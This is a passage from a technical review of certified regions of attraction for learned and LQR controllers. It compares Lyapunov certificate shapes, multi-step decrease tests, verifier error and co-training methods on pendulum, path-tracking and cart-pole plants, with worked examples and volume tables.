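| Convex network, squared term | 33.6 | 211.5 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Ordinary network, absolute-value term | 24.5 | 112.5 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

Verification of the original box failed in only one run, a pendulum run with the convex network and squared term. That run counts as zero in the averages.

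More flexibility did not reliably produce a larger region. The plain quadratic came second on the pendulum and was by far the best on path tracking once the rings were added. The certified area depends on the area of the verified box and the share of it that the sublevel set fills. On the pendulum, the PLNet filled 23 per cent of the original box and the quadratic 10 per cent. Both reached the largest permitted box in four runs out of five, so the PLNet's better fit gave it the larger region. On path tracking, the PLNet again filled slightly more of the original box, 38 per cent against 34. But the quadratic's decrease could still be proved up to a mean half-width of 6.4, compared with 4.0 for the PLNet, and this larger box gave the quadratic the larger region despite its poorer fit. Ledesma Martin and Pauli suggest that the quadratic generalises better outside the training region on this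 plant.

The results come from only five seeds and vary widely. The PLNet's 821 has a standard deviation of 252, and the ordinary network's 194 has a standard deviation of 124. The controllers also differ, because each was trained together with its own certificate. The table therefore compares whole training procedures and, unlike the example of the disc in the octagon, does not isolate the effect of shape.

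A Lyapunov function that decreases at many states outside its largest usable sublevel set is another sign of poor fit. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* gives this as its evidence that the iron-ball controller's true region extends beyond the certified one. That is plausible, but a state where the function decreases isn't necessarily safe, as the corner (1, 1) of the shrinking rotation shows.

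### Decrease at every step

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, study a plant with a single state variable,

x⁺ = 2x + u.

Without control, the state doubles at every step. The controller minimises the sum of x² + u² over all future steps, with the term k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With a small γ, the controller corrects the state less, because a correction takes effort now but reduces the state only at later steps, which have less weight in the sum.

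The optimal controller is linear. It gives the closed loop x⁺ = Fx with

F = 4/(s + 2), where s = 5γ − 1 + √((5γ − 1)² + 4γ).

The loop is stable if F < 1, which holds exactly when γ > 1/3. At γ = 0.8, F is 0.47, so the state more than halves at every step.

The classical test builds a Lyapunov function from J(x), the lowest discounted cost from state x. This cost satisfies J(x) = x² + u² + γJ(x⁺), and rearranging gives

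J(x⁺) − J(x) = −(x² + u²)/γ + ((1 − γ)/γ) J(x).

The last term is positive and exists only because of discounting. To show that the sum is negative anyway, the test uses two bounds. The quantity (x² + u²)/γ is at least x², and J(x) is at most 4.236x², the optimal cost without discounting. Therefore

J(x⁺) − J(x) ≤ (−1 + 4.236(1 − γ)/γ) x²,

which is negative if γ > 4.236/5.236 = 0.809. (The full test can also add a quadratic term to J, but here that does not improve the result.) For γ between 1/3 and 0.809 the controller is stable and the test can't prove it.

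A two-step test allows V to rise temporarily. It requires only that

(σ₁V(x⁺) + σ₂V(x⁺⁺))/2 < V(x),

where x⁺⁺ is the state two steps ahead and the weights σ₁ and σ₂ are non-negative and add up to at least 2. With weights of 1.54 and 0.46, Long and colleagues prove stability for γ above 0.623. With more steps, the threshold approaches 1/3.

The gap between 1/3 and 0.809 comes from over-approximation in the classical test's two bounds, not from the requirement of stepwise decrease. In this example J(x) is a multiple of x², which falls at every step whenever F < 1, so an exact one-step check would succeed for every γ above 1/3.

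Stepwise decrease is a real obstacle in the closed loop

(x₁, x₂) → (2x₂, x₁/8).

Both coordinates shrink by a factor of 4 every two steps, so every trajectory converges. With V(x) = x₁² + x₂², the state (0, 1) moves to (2, 0), and V rises from 1 to 4, then falls to 1/16 at the next step. No disc passes the one-step test, because that test requires V to fall at every step. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the two-step average for this state is (0.4 × 4 + 1.6/16)/2 = 0.85, which is below the current value of 1. All other states except the origin also pass the two-step test.

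The unit disc is still not invariant, since the trajectory starting at (0, 1) leaves it. A multi-step test proves that every trajectory from the set converges, but not that it stays in the set. Long and colleagues also check that the intermediate states remain in the box, so a trajectory that leaves the certified set stays in the box and returns to the set within the number of steps tested.

An invariant set is nevertheless close at hand. Define W(x) = V(x) + 0.8V(x⁺). Then

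W(x⁺) − W(x) = 0.2V(x⁺) + 0.8V(x⁺⁺) − V(x),

and the two-step condition says precisely that the right side is negative. So W is an ordinary Lyapunov function, and its sublevel sets are ellipses, with W(x) ≈ 1.01x₁² + 4.2x₂². (An appendix by Long and colleagues proposes a similar sum, but with a weight that would have to be below 0.2 here. That is too small, and W would still rise at (0, 1).) The disc failed because it had the wrong shape, and in this example the two-step test does the same job as a better-shaped certificate.

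Long and colleagues also trained neural controllers together with one-, two- and three-step certificates and verified the results formally. They estimated the certified volumes from a million random points, repeated ten times:

| Plant | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Path tracking | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Quadrotor, six state variables | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

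The pendulum's region more than doubled, while the other two grew by about 10 per cent. They retrained the controller for each number of steps, so some of the growth may come from larger true regions. They also chose the weights by grid search, a form of tuning the one-step version does not have.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli used the same pendulum and box in their original-box results, where one-step PLNet certificates covered 132 on average. A one-step certificate can therefore cover more than the three-step figure of 89.59, at least with a different controller, so the one-step condition cannot have been the only thing that limited the region to 43.

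### Verifier error

A verifier replaces the next state with a set that is certain to contain it, and this set is usually too large. Suppose that in the shrinking rotation it always reaches a distance e too far. A disc of radius r really moves onto a disc of radius 0.9r, but the verifier can confirm only that the next state lies within 0.9r + e of the origin. It can prove the disc invariant if

0.9r + e ≤ r, that is, r ≥ 10e.

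The disc also has to fit in the square, so r can be at most 1. With e = 0.05, the verifier can certify any disc with a radius between 0.5 and 1. The largest is still the unit disc, so the volume ratio is still 0.865. With e = 0.1, the verifier can certify only the unit disc. With any larger error, it can't certify any disc, and the ratio drops to zero.

Verifier error of this kind does not shrink the largest certifiable disc until it exceeds a threshold, above which no disc can be certified. The threshold depends on how fast the closed loop contracts. If each step multiplied distances by 0.99 instead of 0.9, the condition would be r ≥ 100e, and an error just above 0.01 would rule out every disc. A slow controller therefore needs a more precise verifier than a fast one, even if both have the same true region.

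*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) distinguishes two sources of this error in bound propagation. *Geometric loss* arises when the verifier encloses a set in a simpler one, such as a box. It occurs even in the shrinking rotation, which has no neural network. One step turns a square of half-width r by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10 per cent. The smallest upright box around the result has a half-width of 0.9 × √2 × r = 1.27r, which is 27 per cent larger than that of the original square. Because the error is proportional to r, choosing a larger square does not help.

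*Functional loss* arises when the verifier replaces a nonlinear function with linear bounds. Consider a ReLU neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 1. The tightest linear upper bound on its output is (z + 1)/2, which exceeds the true output by as much as 0.5, at z = 0. If z lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the largest error is 0.25. Verifiers split boxes into smaller cells to reduce this error.

Nonlinear plants need such bounds too. Wu and colleagues enclose the plant's dynamics between two linear functions on each cell. When the solver reports a violation, they test it on the exact dynamics and split the cell only if the violation is false.

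Errors also build up when a verifier applies a network repeatedly. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) tests this with networks that predict the next state of a system of tanks. The enclosures were zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes that follow rotations exactly, but they still diverged over several time steps for an ordinary eight-layer network. Enclosures stayed close to the sampled states for a network with a special monotone structure, which permits a simpler way of computing bounds. An ordinary invariance proof avoids most of this accumulation because it covers only one step. A multi-step certificate reintroduces some of it, and Long and colleagues report longer verification times for this reason.

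Splitting the region into smaller cells can in principle reduce the error as far as necessary, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. Li and colleagues verified each of their two-dimensional systems in about four seconds, but the four-dimensional cart-pole took 21 hours. They could not verify the Lyapunov condition over the whole estimated region for a six-dimensional quadrotor, although a gradient search found no violation in that region.

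Li and colleagues proved that the smaller set V ≤ 0.2 is invariant, which took 58 hours. They only had to show that V decreases in the thin band between 0.2 and 0.20001 and that no trajectory escapes through the side of the box. A continuous-time trajectory cannot jump over the band, so it can't get out. The proof does not show that trajectories inside the set converge. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to loose bounds on the products of derivatives in the continuous-time condition, so the large difference between the region that survived the search and the set with a proof comes mainly from the verifier.

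A safety margin based on a Lipschitz constant also makes the certified set smaller. Vahs, Han and Tumova (2024), in *Finding Control Invariant Sets via Lipschitz Constants of Linear Programs*, look for controlled invariant sets, so no learned controller is involved. They check a finite number of points on the edge of a set. At each point, some admissible input must push the state inwards at a speed of at least L × d, where d is the radius of the piece of edge that the point covers and L limits how fast the inward speed can change along that piece. More points mean smaller pieces and a smaller margin. For a mass pushed along a line, the set grew as they went from 10 to 20 to 50 points, though the extra points also gave the edge more freedom to bend. For a pendulum, the set with 50 points was still smaller than the maximal set from a Hamilton–Jacobi computation, and Vahs and colleagues attribute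 the difference to the Lipschitz constants.

### The neighbourhood of the target

Verifier error is also why most proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. In the shrinking rotation, V falls by 0.19r² in one step from a state at distance r from the origin. If a verifier can confirm only decreases of more than 0.001, it fails at every state within about 0.073 of the origin.

Wu and colleagues exclude all states whose coordinates are all smaller than 0.1 in absolute value. They describe this as less than 0.007 per cent of the verified box for the pendulum and 0.01 per cent for the cart with a pole. It can be a much larger share of the certified region. For the cart, the excluded cube has a volume of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, about 8 per cent of the certified region's mean volume of 0.021. In four dimensions, a cube with that share of the volume is roughly half as wide as the region.

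Excluding the cube weakens the guarantee, but the volume ratio does not reflect this because published volumes normally include the cube. Outside the cube, V falls by at least a fixed amount ζ at each step, so a trajectory from x₀ must reach the cube within about V(x₀)/ζ steps. Inside the cube, V may rise, and the trajectory may leave the cube at the next step. Wu and colleagues show that the trajectory then stays in the set where V ≤ cε, with ε = 0.1 here, and keeps returning to the cube. The constant c grows with the Lipschitz constants of the plant, the controller and the Lyapunov function.

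This argument works only if cε is smaller than ρ, the level that defines the certified region. This condition can fail when the networks are steep and the region is small, and then, because of the excluded cube, the argument no longer proves that the whole set is invariant.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding a small sublevel set instead of a cube. If V decreases everywhere between the levels c₁ and c₂, and no trajectory leaves through the side of the box, then both sublevel sets are invariant and every trajectory from the larger one enters the smaller one in finite time. This doesn't prove convergence inside the smaller set, but a local proof, such as the one Fici and colleagues used for their balancing robot, can do so if it covers that whole set.

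## How large is the measured gap when the controller is held fixed?

With the controller held fixed, the volume ratio ranges from nearly 1, for a flexible certificate on a pendulum, to less than 0.003, for a simple one on a balancing robot. Few studies print both volumes. Most plot the two regions side by side or give the certified region as a share of the search box, which is a different number. Their data can still bound the ratio from one side:

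- If the search box is also the safety constraint, the true region lies inside it. The certified share of the box is then a lower bound on the volume ratio.
- If simulated runs converge from all over some larger set, the region of attraction contains that set. The certified volume divided by the volume of the larger set is then an upper bound.

Most of the fixed controllers in these comparisons are *linear-quadratic regulators* (LQRs) rather than learned controllers. An LQR applies u = −Kx, where the gains K minimise a sum of squared state errors and squared inputs for a linear approximation of the plant. Real actuators clip this input at a maximum and a minimum. A clipped LQR with one input is the same function as a ReLU network with two neurons. This makes it a good reference case, because if a proof leaves most of its true safe region uncertified, the size of the network cannot be the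 cause.

### Inverted pendulums

The comparison of several certificates with one simulated region goes back at least to Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*. Their plant is a pendulum with a motor too weak to recover it once it leans beyond a certain angle, and their controller is a clipped LQR. They simulated every state on a grid and counted the ones that converged. They then compared this region with the largest usable sublevel sets of three Lyapunov functions:

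- a quadratic function, the cost that the LQR minimises;
- a polynomial of degree six from a sum-of-squares program;
- a neural network of the form V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ has three layers of 64 neurons.

The structure of φ guarantees that V is positive everywhere except at the target, so training only has to adjust its shape. Training starts from a small sublevel set that passes the check. It simulates states just outside the set for a fixed number of steps and labels those that end up inside it as safe. It then adjusts the network so that the sublevel set grows towards the safe states, checks again that V decreases, and repeats.

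After 18 rounds, the neural certificate covered most of the simulated region, and Richards and colleagues describe the covered fraction as approaching 1. The other two sets were visibly smaller, but the paper shows them only in a plot. The polynomial's poor result is weak evidence about polynomials in general, because the program that computed its certificate ignored the torque limit and so optimised it for a different closed loop from the one it had to certify.

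The result shows that the proof gap can be almost zero for a simple controller with two state variables. The check used a grid of points with a Lipschitz margin, so it cannot succeed arbitrarily close to the target, and the fraction near 1 includes a small neighbourhood around the target that this check alone does not certify.

*Lyapunov-Based Certified Region-of-Attraction Estimation for Constrained LQR-Controlled Systems* repeats the comparison for nine torque-limited pendulums, again under LQR. The pendulums have three different lengths, and their motors are limited to a half, a quarter or an eighth of the largest torque that gravity can exert. With half of that torque, a pendulum at rest more than 30 degrees from upright must fall, since sin 30° = 0.5. With an eighth, the angle is about 7 degrees.

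A pendulum that is already swinging towards the top can start much further away. Without friction or motor torque, it just reaches the top if

θ̇ = −2√(g/l) sin(θ/2),

where θ is the angle from upright, l the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The true region is a band that runs roughly along this curve, and an ellipse around the origin cannot follow it far. The study therefore adds an energy term to the quadratic cost xᵀSx:

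V = (√(2mgl) sin(θ/2) + √(m/2) l θ̇)² + k xᵀSx,

where m is the mass. The first term is zero exactly on the curve, so the sublevel sets stretch along it. The second makes V positive everywhere else and makes it decrease near the target.

For each pendulum, Demirhan Coskun and colleagues simulated 100,000 random starts for 10 seconds. The set from the new function was less conservative overall than the quadratic one, and every start inside either set converged. The new function took only slightly more computing time, 0.143 seconds against 0.126, but they chose the weight k by hand for each pendulum. They plot the regions but don't give their volumes, so the study provides no volume ratio.

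The comparison is weaker because the study calls its regions certified but finds the level of each sublevel set by random sampling. The algorithm starts with a level that is too high and lowers it whenever V fails to decrease at a sampled state. The level approaches the correct value from above, so the set may still be too large after finitely many samples. A verifier such as dReal would have to check the final set before it counted as certified in the sense used here.

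The simulated regions may also be inaccurate for the shortest pendulum. The study uses an integration step of 0.1 seconds, which is longer than the time constant of the fastest mode in that pendulum's linearised closed loop (about 0.05 seconds).

### The Van der Pol oscillator

The Van der Pol oscillator has no controller, but it is a standard test for certificates because its true region is easy to compute. With time reversed, it follows

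ẋ₁ = −x₂,
ẋ₂ = x₁ + (x₁² − 1)x₂.

A single closed orbit surrounds the origin. Every trajectory that starts inside it converges to the origin, and every trajectory from outside diverges. Numerical integration around the orbit gives an enclosed area of about 13.7.

The standard quadratic certificate comes from the linear part of the system, and its certified area can be worked out by hand. It is

V(x) = 1.5x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂²,

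and along trajectories its derivative is

V̇ = −x₁² − x₂² + x₁²x₂(2x₂ − x₁).

The certified region is the largest sublevel set in which V̇ stays negative. On the line x₂ = tx₁, V̇ reaches zero where

V = (1 + t²)(1.5 − t + t²) / (t(2t − 1)),

provided that the denominator is positive. The smallest such value is 2.30, at t ≈ −0.88. The ellipse V < 2.30 has an area of 2.30π/√1.25 ≈ 6.48, so the volume ratio is 6.48/13.7 ≈ 0.47. The calculation involves no verifier error, and the search box plays no part, so the missing half comes from the choice of this quadratic function.

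Dividing by the area of the search box would have given a very different figure. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) uses the box from −3 to 3 in each coordinate, whose area is 36. The ellipse fills 18 per cent of it, and even a perfect certificate would fill only 38 per cent.

They also optimised the quadratic function to make its region as large as possible, but the result stayed close to the standard ellipse. Their neural certificate did much better. It has the form

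V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx,

where φ is a network with one layer of 512 neurons. Training directly maximises the number of grid points in the estimated region. A point counts only if V̇ is negative there and at every grid point where V is equally low or lower. In the plots, the resulting region nearly fills the closed orbit.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos verify the estimated region in two parts. Near the origin, they choose P so that V behaves like a quadratic function whose decrease they can prove by hand. This covers the small neighbourhood that most numerical proofs leave out. Elsewhere, they place a small square around each grid point and use dReal to search it for a violation. If dReal finds one, they discard that grid point and all points with a higher value of V.

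The violations lay along the edge of the region. With 50 grid points per axis, each square is about 0.12 wide, and the closed orbit is about 14.3 long. A layer one square thick around the edge would contain about an eighth of the true area. If verification failed throughout that layer and nowhere else, the volume ratio would still be about 0.87, far above the ellipse's 0.47. This only illustrates how much area the grid spacing could exclude, because the study plots the verified region but doesn't give its area.

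### The two-wheeled pendulum

The gap is far wider for the balancing robot. Fici and colleagues estimated its region by simulation and found a volume of about 10.5 in the slice where the robot's position is zero. They describe the certified set as very small and don't give its volume, but the gains and limits they report are enough to bound its size.

The proof holds only within a radius ρ of the target, where the nonlinear remainder of the closed loop must stay below a fixed fraction γ of the distance from the target. The study's formula for γ and its printed matrices imply that γ is less than 0.075.

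Clipping alone breaks this condition close to the target. The motor accepts at most 2.2 volts and the vector of controller gains has a length of 13.1, so in the direction where its output grows fastest, the LQR reaches the limit at a distance of 2.2/13.1 = 0.168 from the target. (The distance mixes metres, radians and their rates, as in the proof.) At a distance of 0.18, the LQR's output exceeds the limit by 0.15 volts. This shortfall moves the next state by about 0.10, which is 56 per cent of the distance, and the other nonlinear terms are too small there to cancel it.

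The certified set must therefore lie inside a ball of radius 0.18. In the three-dimensional slice, this ball has a volume of 0.024, so the volume ratio is at most 0.024/10.5 ≈ 0.0023. The cube root of this ratio is 0.13, so on average the certified set is at most 13 per cent as wide as the sampled region. The certified set is smaller than this bound because it is an ellipsoid inside the ball.

This ratio reflects a deliberately simple proof. Fici and colleagues needed the set only as a stopping test for their simulations, and a small set is enough for that. They suggest enlarging it by repeatedly adding the states that reach it in one step.

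Two predictive controllers, one of them designed to withstand disturbances, stabilised the same 58.48 per cent of starts as the LQR, so the three true regions are probably very similar. The certified set applies to all three controllers because, inside it, no constraint is active and they all apply the same input.

Under the LQR, the real robot recovered after disturbances pushed it to a tilt of 0.21 radians and a tilt rate of 1.5 rad/s, well outside the certified ball. In a second experiment, it fell after reaching a tilt of 0.5 radians at 2.6 rad/s. That rate lies outside the sampled box, so the fall does not test the edge of the region estimated in simulation.

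### From two state variables to four

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, report certified regions for four plants under bounded disturbances. They compare three kinds of controller: an LQR with a quadratic certificate; a controller trained together with a neural certificate by an earlier method, Neural Lyapunov Control (NLC); and their own co-trained controller, which they verify by branch and bound. Their percentages appear to be shares of the search box, since their training tries to cover as much of the box as possible. The calculations below assume this.

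The percentages alone cannot show whether a small region reflects a weak proof or a weak controller, because the controllers differ. Simulations by Wei and colleagues can help distinguish the two. For each plant, they drew 200 starting states from the edge of their own certified region and ran the other controllers from the same states. These states generally lie far outside the regions certified for the other controllers.

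For the pendulum, path-following and cart-pole plants, the study reports a finite average settling time for every controller it compares, which implies that all the runs settled. On the third-order plant, all the NLC runs settled, as did 195 of the 200 LQR runs. A region of attraction has no holes, so if every trajectory from the edge of a set converges, every trajectory from inside it does too. The other controllers' regions of attraction therefore seem to contain all or nearly all of the larger set.

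This gives approximate upper bounds on their volume ratios. The larger set in each row is the smallest region certified for any of the study's own controllers on that plant, so the bounds are more likely too high than too low. The last column gives the square, cube or fourth root of each bound, for plants with two, three or four state variables respectively.

| Plant (state variables) | Controller | Certified share of box | Larger set's share | Volume ratio at most | Relative width at most |
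|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | LQR | 23.28% | 71.86% | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Pendulum (2) | NLC | 28.57% | 71.86% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Path following (2) | LQR | 50.58% | 62.06% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Path following (2) | NLC | 44.09% | 62.06% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Third-order system (3) | LQR | 0.12% | 39.78% | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| Third-order system (3) | NLC | 2.59% | 39.78% | 0.065 | 0.40 |
| Cart with a pole (4) | LQR | 0.19% | 5.36% | 0.035 | 0.43 |

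Only the NLC rows have learned controllers. On the pendulum, the NLC proof covers at most about two fifths of the states from which the controller works, and on the third-order system at most about a fifteenth.

The LQR on the third-order system is the most striking case. In simulations, it succeeded from 97.5 per cent of the starts on the edge of a set more than 300 times as large as its certified region. Wei and colleagues attribute the tiny certified region to the controller, which they describe as only locally stable, but their simulations suggest that the proof is responsible. Judging the LQR by its certificate would have meant rejecting a controller that works over much of the box.

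These bounds are estimates, for several reasons:

- Even 200 successes out of 200 leave room for failures on up to about 1.5 per cent of the edge, by the 3/n rule.
- A simulation uses one particular disturbance, whereas a certified region has to withstand all permitted ones.
- The certified regions must stay inside the box, but a run that left the box briefly and then settled still counts as a success.

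The last difference matters most if the box represents a real safety limit. The ratios in the table compare a set certified to stay in the box with a region of attraction that may extend outside it. The same certificates would look less conservative if they were compared with the largest invariant set within the box.

Wei and colleagues also tried certificates with more layers for their own controllers. Going from two layers to four raised the certified share of the box from 71.86 to 75.15 per cent on the pendulum and from 62.06 to 63.88 per cent on path following. It rose from 39.78 to 41.89 per cent on the third-order system and from 5.36 to 5.43 per cent on the cart with a pole. These gains are small, which suggests that two layers were already flexible enough to fit most of the region this training method could certify.

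The drop from 75 per cent on the pendulum to 5 per cent on the cart does not show that proofs become 15 times as conservative with two more dimensions. The largest ellipsoid that fits in a box fills 79 per cent of it in two dimensions but only 31 per cent in four. The cart's true region may also fill a small share of its box, but no simulation in the study measures that share.

### Bracketing the best attainable region

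A calculation that does not depend on the controller can also bound the gap. The true region always lies inside the maximal controlled invariant set. This gives

volume ratio ≥ certified volume ÷ volume of the maximal controlled invariant set.

Ye and colleagues bound this maximal set from inside and outside with two computable sets. Their plant model uses a neural network to correct the errors of a conventional model, but there is no learned controller. They divide the permitted states into small boxes and sort the boxes into three groups. The first group forms a controlled invariant set, which is the inner approximation. Boxes in the second group lie entirely outside the maximal set. The remaining boxes are undecided, and adding them to the first group gives the outer approximation.

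A box can belong to the inner set only if some input sends all of its states back into the set. To check an input, the method bounds every coordinate of the box's next state between two linear functions of the input. The result of this check can change only where one of these bounds crosses a face of a box. These crossings divide the infinitely many inputs into a finite number of pieces. The result is the same throughout each piece, so testing one input per piece is enough.

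The test is also complete in the limit. If some input sends a state strictly into the interior of the set, any sufficiently small box around that state will pass. Smaller boxes can therefore tighten the inner approximation, but they require more computation.

A plant with one state variable shows how the bracket works. Take

x⁺ = 2x + u, with |u| ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ 1.5.

A state x above 1 moves to at least 2x − 1, which is larger than x, so no input can stop it from growing. By symmetry, the maximal controlled invariant set is the interval from −1 to 1, with length 2.

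With boxes of width 0.15, the box from 0.75 to 0.9 passes the inner test because u = −1 sends it to the interval from 0.5 to 0.8. The next box fails because even its best image reaches 1.1, beyond the box's own edge at 1.05. The inner set therefore runs from −0.9 to 0.9. For the outer set, the box from 1.35 to 1.5 is ruled out first because all its successors are at least 1.7. The box from 1.2 to 1.35 is ruled out next because its successors are at least 1.4, and everything beyond 1.35 has already been ruled out. The process stops there, so the outer set runs from −1.2 to 1.2. The length is therefore between 1.8 and 2.4, and halving the box width narrows this range to between 1.95 and 2.25.

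Now suppose the controller is u = −1.5x, clipped at ±1. For |x| up to 2/3 there is no clipping and the state halves at each step, so a simple certificate can cover this interval, which has length 1.33. Dividing 1.33 by the outer length of 2.25 shows, without simulation, that the volume ratio is at least 0.59. The actual ratio is 1.33/2 = 0.67, because this controller's true safe region runs from −1 to 1.

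Dividing 1.33 by the inner approximation's 1.95 shows that the certificate covers at most 68 per cent of the maximal set. The volume ratio could still be higher, because a poor controller might have a true region much smaller than the maximal set, and its certificate might cover all of that region.

For the pendulum in Wei and colleagues, the maximal set is simple enough to estimate directly. The box allows angles from −π to π and speeds up to 3 rad/s. The motor can exert 15 N m, while gravity exerts at most 9.81 N m, so it can always slow the pendulum down. The only hopeless states are those moving outwards too fast and too close to the limit on the angle. At a distance d from that limit, and ignoring the small disturbance, full braking stops the pendulum in time only if

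θ̇²/2 ≤ 15d − 9.81(1 − cos d).

At 3 rad/s this requires d ≥ 0.34. The condition removes an area of 0.32 from each of two opposite corners, out of the box's area of 37.7. The best possible controller could therefore keep about 98 per cent of the box safe.

The study's own certificates cover 72 to 75 per cent of the box, which puts their volume ratios for invariance within the box at 0.73 to 0.76 or higher. So at most about a quarter of each controller's true region is uncertified, however good the controller is.

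A similar calculation for path following, where the vehicle needs room to turn before it reaches the edge, puts the maximal set at about 96 per cent of the box, so the ratios are at least 0.65 to 0.67. For the third-order system and the cart with a pole, the only simple outer bound is the box itself, which gives ratios of at least 0.40 and 0.05 respectively. The gap for the cart could therefore be anything from negligible to almost the entire true region.

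## How much do certified regions grow when controller and certificate are trained together?

Co-training adjusts the controller and its certificate together so that the certificate can describe the final closed loop. On standard plants with two state variables, the largest certified regions published in 2025 are about two to six times as large as those of the best earlier co-training methods. On a cart that balances a pole, the factor is about 330. These factors compare certified regions only with each other, not with the true safe regions, and much of the growth comes from letting the region extend beyond a fixed box.

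### The training loop

Training needs a number that measures how badly a state x breaks the Lyapunov condition. A common choice is

violation(x) = max(0, V(g(x)) − V(x) + δ),

where g is the closed loop and δ a small margin. The violation is zero if V falls by at least δ in one step. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use it in a loop with five steps:

1. Train the controller to imitate an LQR. A random controller usually makes the closed loop unstable, and joint training from such a start often fails.
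2. Keep this controller fixed and train V to decrease along its trajectories.
3. Sample states, compute their violations, and adjust the weights of both networks to reduce them.
4. Every ten passes, search for counterexamples. The search starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that most increases V(g(x)) − V(x), the change in V over one step, pushing the state back if it leaves the training box. Any state that breaks the condition joins the training set.
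5. Run the verifier on the whole box. If it finds violations, add them to the training set and return to step 3.

The number of rounds depends on the type of certificate. On the pendulum, PLNet and quadratic certificates passed the verifier in the first round of all five runs. An ordinary network with an absolute-value term needed 9.4 rounds on average.

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) proposed an early loop of this kind for continuous-time plants, and Wu and colleagues extended the approach to a broad class of discrete-time plants. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (Wang, Andersson and Tron, 2024) uses a variant in which a mixed-integer program finds the worst violation in a region and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. To enlarge the region, they maximise a square that fits inside the sublevel set.

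Training can remove a violation by changing either the controller network or the certificate network V. With the plant x⁺ = 2x + u and the controller u = −0.5x, the state grows by half at each step, so no Lyapunov function exists and the controller has to change. In the loop (x₁, x₂) → (2x₂, x₁/8), every trajectory already converges, so only V needs to change. Co-training can narrow the controller gap and the proof gap at once, so the final volume does not show how much of the growth came from each.

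### Larger regions in a fixed box

Training only to reduce violations favours tiny regions, because a sublevel set with almost no states has almost no violations. Training therefore also has to reward size. Yang and colleagues pick states that they want the region to contain, initially from a level set of the LQR's Lyapunov function, and add a penalty on V when the region leaves them out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, instead sample random states from the box and set a target for the share of them that the region should contain. They raise this target as high as they can while training still works.

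Shi and colleagues also train the networks on whole cells of states instead of single counterexamples. A verifier has to bound the violation over each cell, and its bounds may be too loose for a proof even if no state violates the condition. They therefore train the networks to reduce the verifier's upper bound on each cell. They split the cells that fail, and the verifier can start from the final set. For a quadrotor with six state variables, training started with 46,336 cells and ended with 29 million, of which 95.6 per cent needed no further splitting.

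The baselines were models that Yang and colleagues had released, and the comparison used the same network sizes and verifier. The certified region grew from 239 to 505 for a pendulum with a strong motor, from 18.3 to 20.8 for path tracking, and from 3.3 to 54.4 for the quadrotor. Verifying the quadrotor took 49 seconds instead of 1.1 hours, although training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes. On a harder quadrotor task, in which the controller has to estimate the state from distance measurements, the region's volume grew 164-fold. That problem has eight dimensions, so the region became about 1.9 times as wide on average in each dimension.

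### A box that grows during training

All these methods fix the training box in advance. Li and colleagues argue that much of the remaining conservatism comes from the choice of box and training states, and their method chooses both during training. It works in continuous time and has two stages.

The first stage fits V to Zubov's equation, so that V approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. A gradient search selects one batch of training states inside the current region estimate and another where V is close to 1. Training only on outside states could shrink the estimated region towards the target, while training only on inside states would not push it to grow. In higher dimensions, random sampling would rarely find states inside the region estimate.

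At regular intervals, the program simulates trajectories from inside the estimate. It resizes the box to contain the farthest states that convergent trajectories reach, then enlarges it by a fixed factor. In one run for the pendulum with a strong motor, the limit on angle grew from 1 to 30 radians in either direction, and the limit on speed grew from 2 to 120 rad/s. For the cart, the limits grew from 0.4 in every coordinate to between 3.6 and 13.2.

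The second stage trains on counterexamples. Extra penalties keep V close to 1 at the edge of the box and nearly unchanged at the target, so this stage refines the region without reshaping it.

### Volumes and success rates

Li and colleagues ran their method and three earlier ones with five random seeds each. The table gives the mean volume and standard deviation, with the success rate in brackets. The second-to-last column gives their gain over the best mean among the earlier methods, and the last column gives the strongest test their regions passed.

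| Plant (state variables) | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Gain | Strongest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator with control (2) | – | 1.36 ± 1.57 (80%) | 20.2 ± 18.3 (80%) | 57.6 ± 3.4 (100%) | 2.9 | Formal proof |
| Double integrator (2) | – | 18.2 ± 16.2 (60%) | 130.3 ± 3.9 (60%) | 302.5 ± 10.7 (100%) | 2.3 | Formal proof |
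| Pendulum, strong motor (2) | 61 ± 31 (100%) | 70.6 ± 12.2 (100%) | 487.5 ± 58.5 (80%) | 2,946.5 ± 149.1 (100%) | 6.0 | Formal proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor (2) | – | 217.3 ± 6.1 (60%) | 306.3 ± 48.7 (40%) | 1,169.2 ± 124.5 (100%) | 3.8 | Formal proof |
| Path tracking, wide steering range (2) | 9 ± 3.5 (100%) | 24.1 ± 0.3 (100%) | 15.3 ± 8.9 (60%) | 122.0 ± 3.7 (100%) | 5.1 | Formal proof |
| Path tracking, narrow steering range (2) | – | 14.9 ± 0.2 (100%) | 12.5 ± 6.5 (100%) | 73.8 ± 12.5 (100%) | 5.0 | Formal proof |
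| Cart with a pole (4) | 0.021 ± 0.012 (100%) | – | 0.93 (20%) | 306.1 ± 54.2 (100%) | 330 | Formal proof |
| Planar aircraft (6) | – | – | 49.9 ± 3.9 (80%) | 19,100 ± 2,300 (100%) | 380 | Counterexample search |
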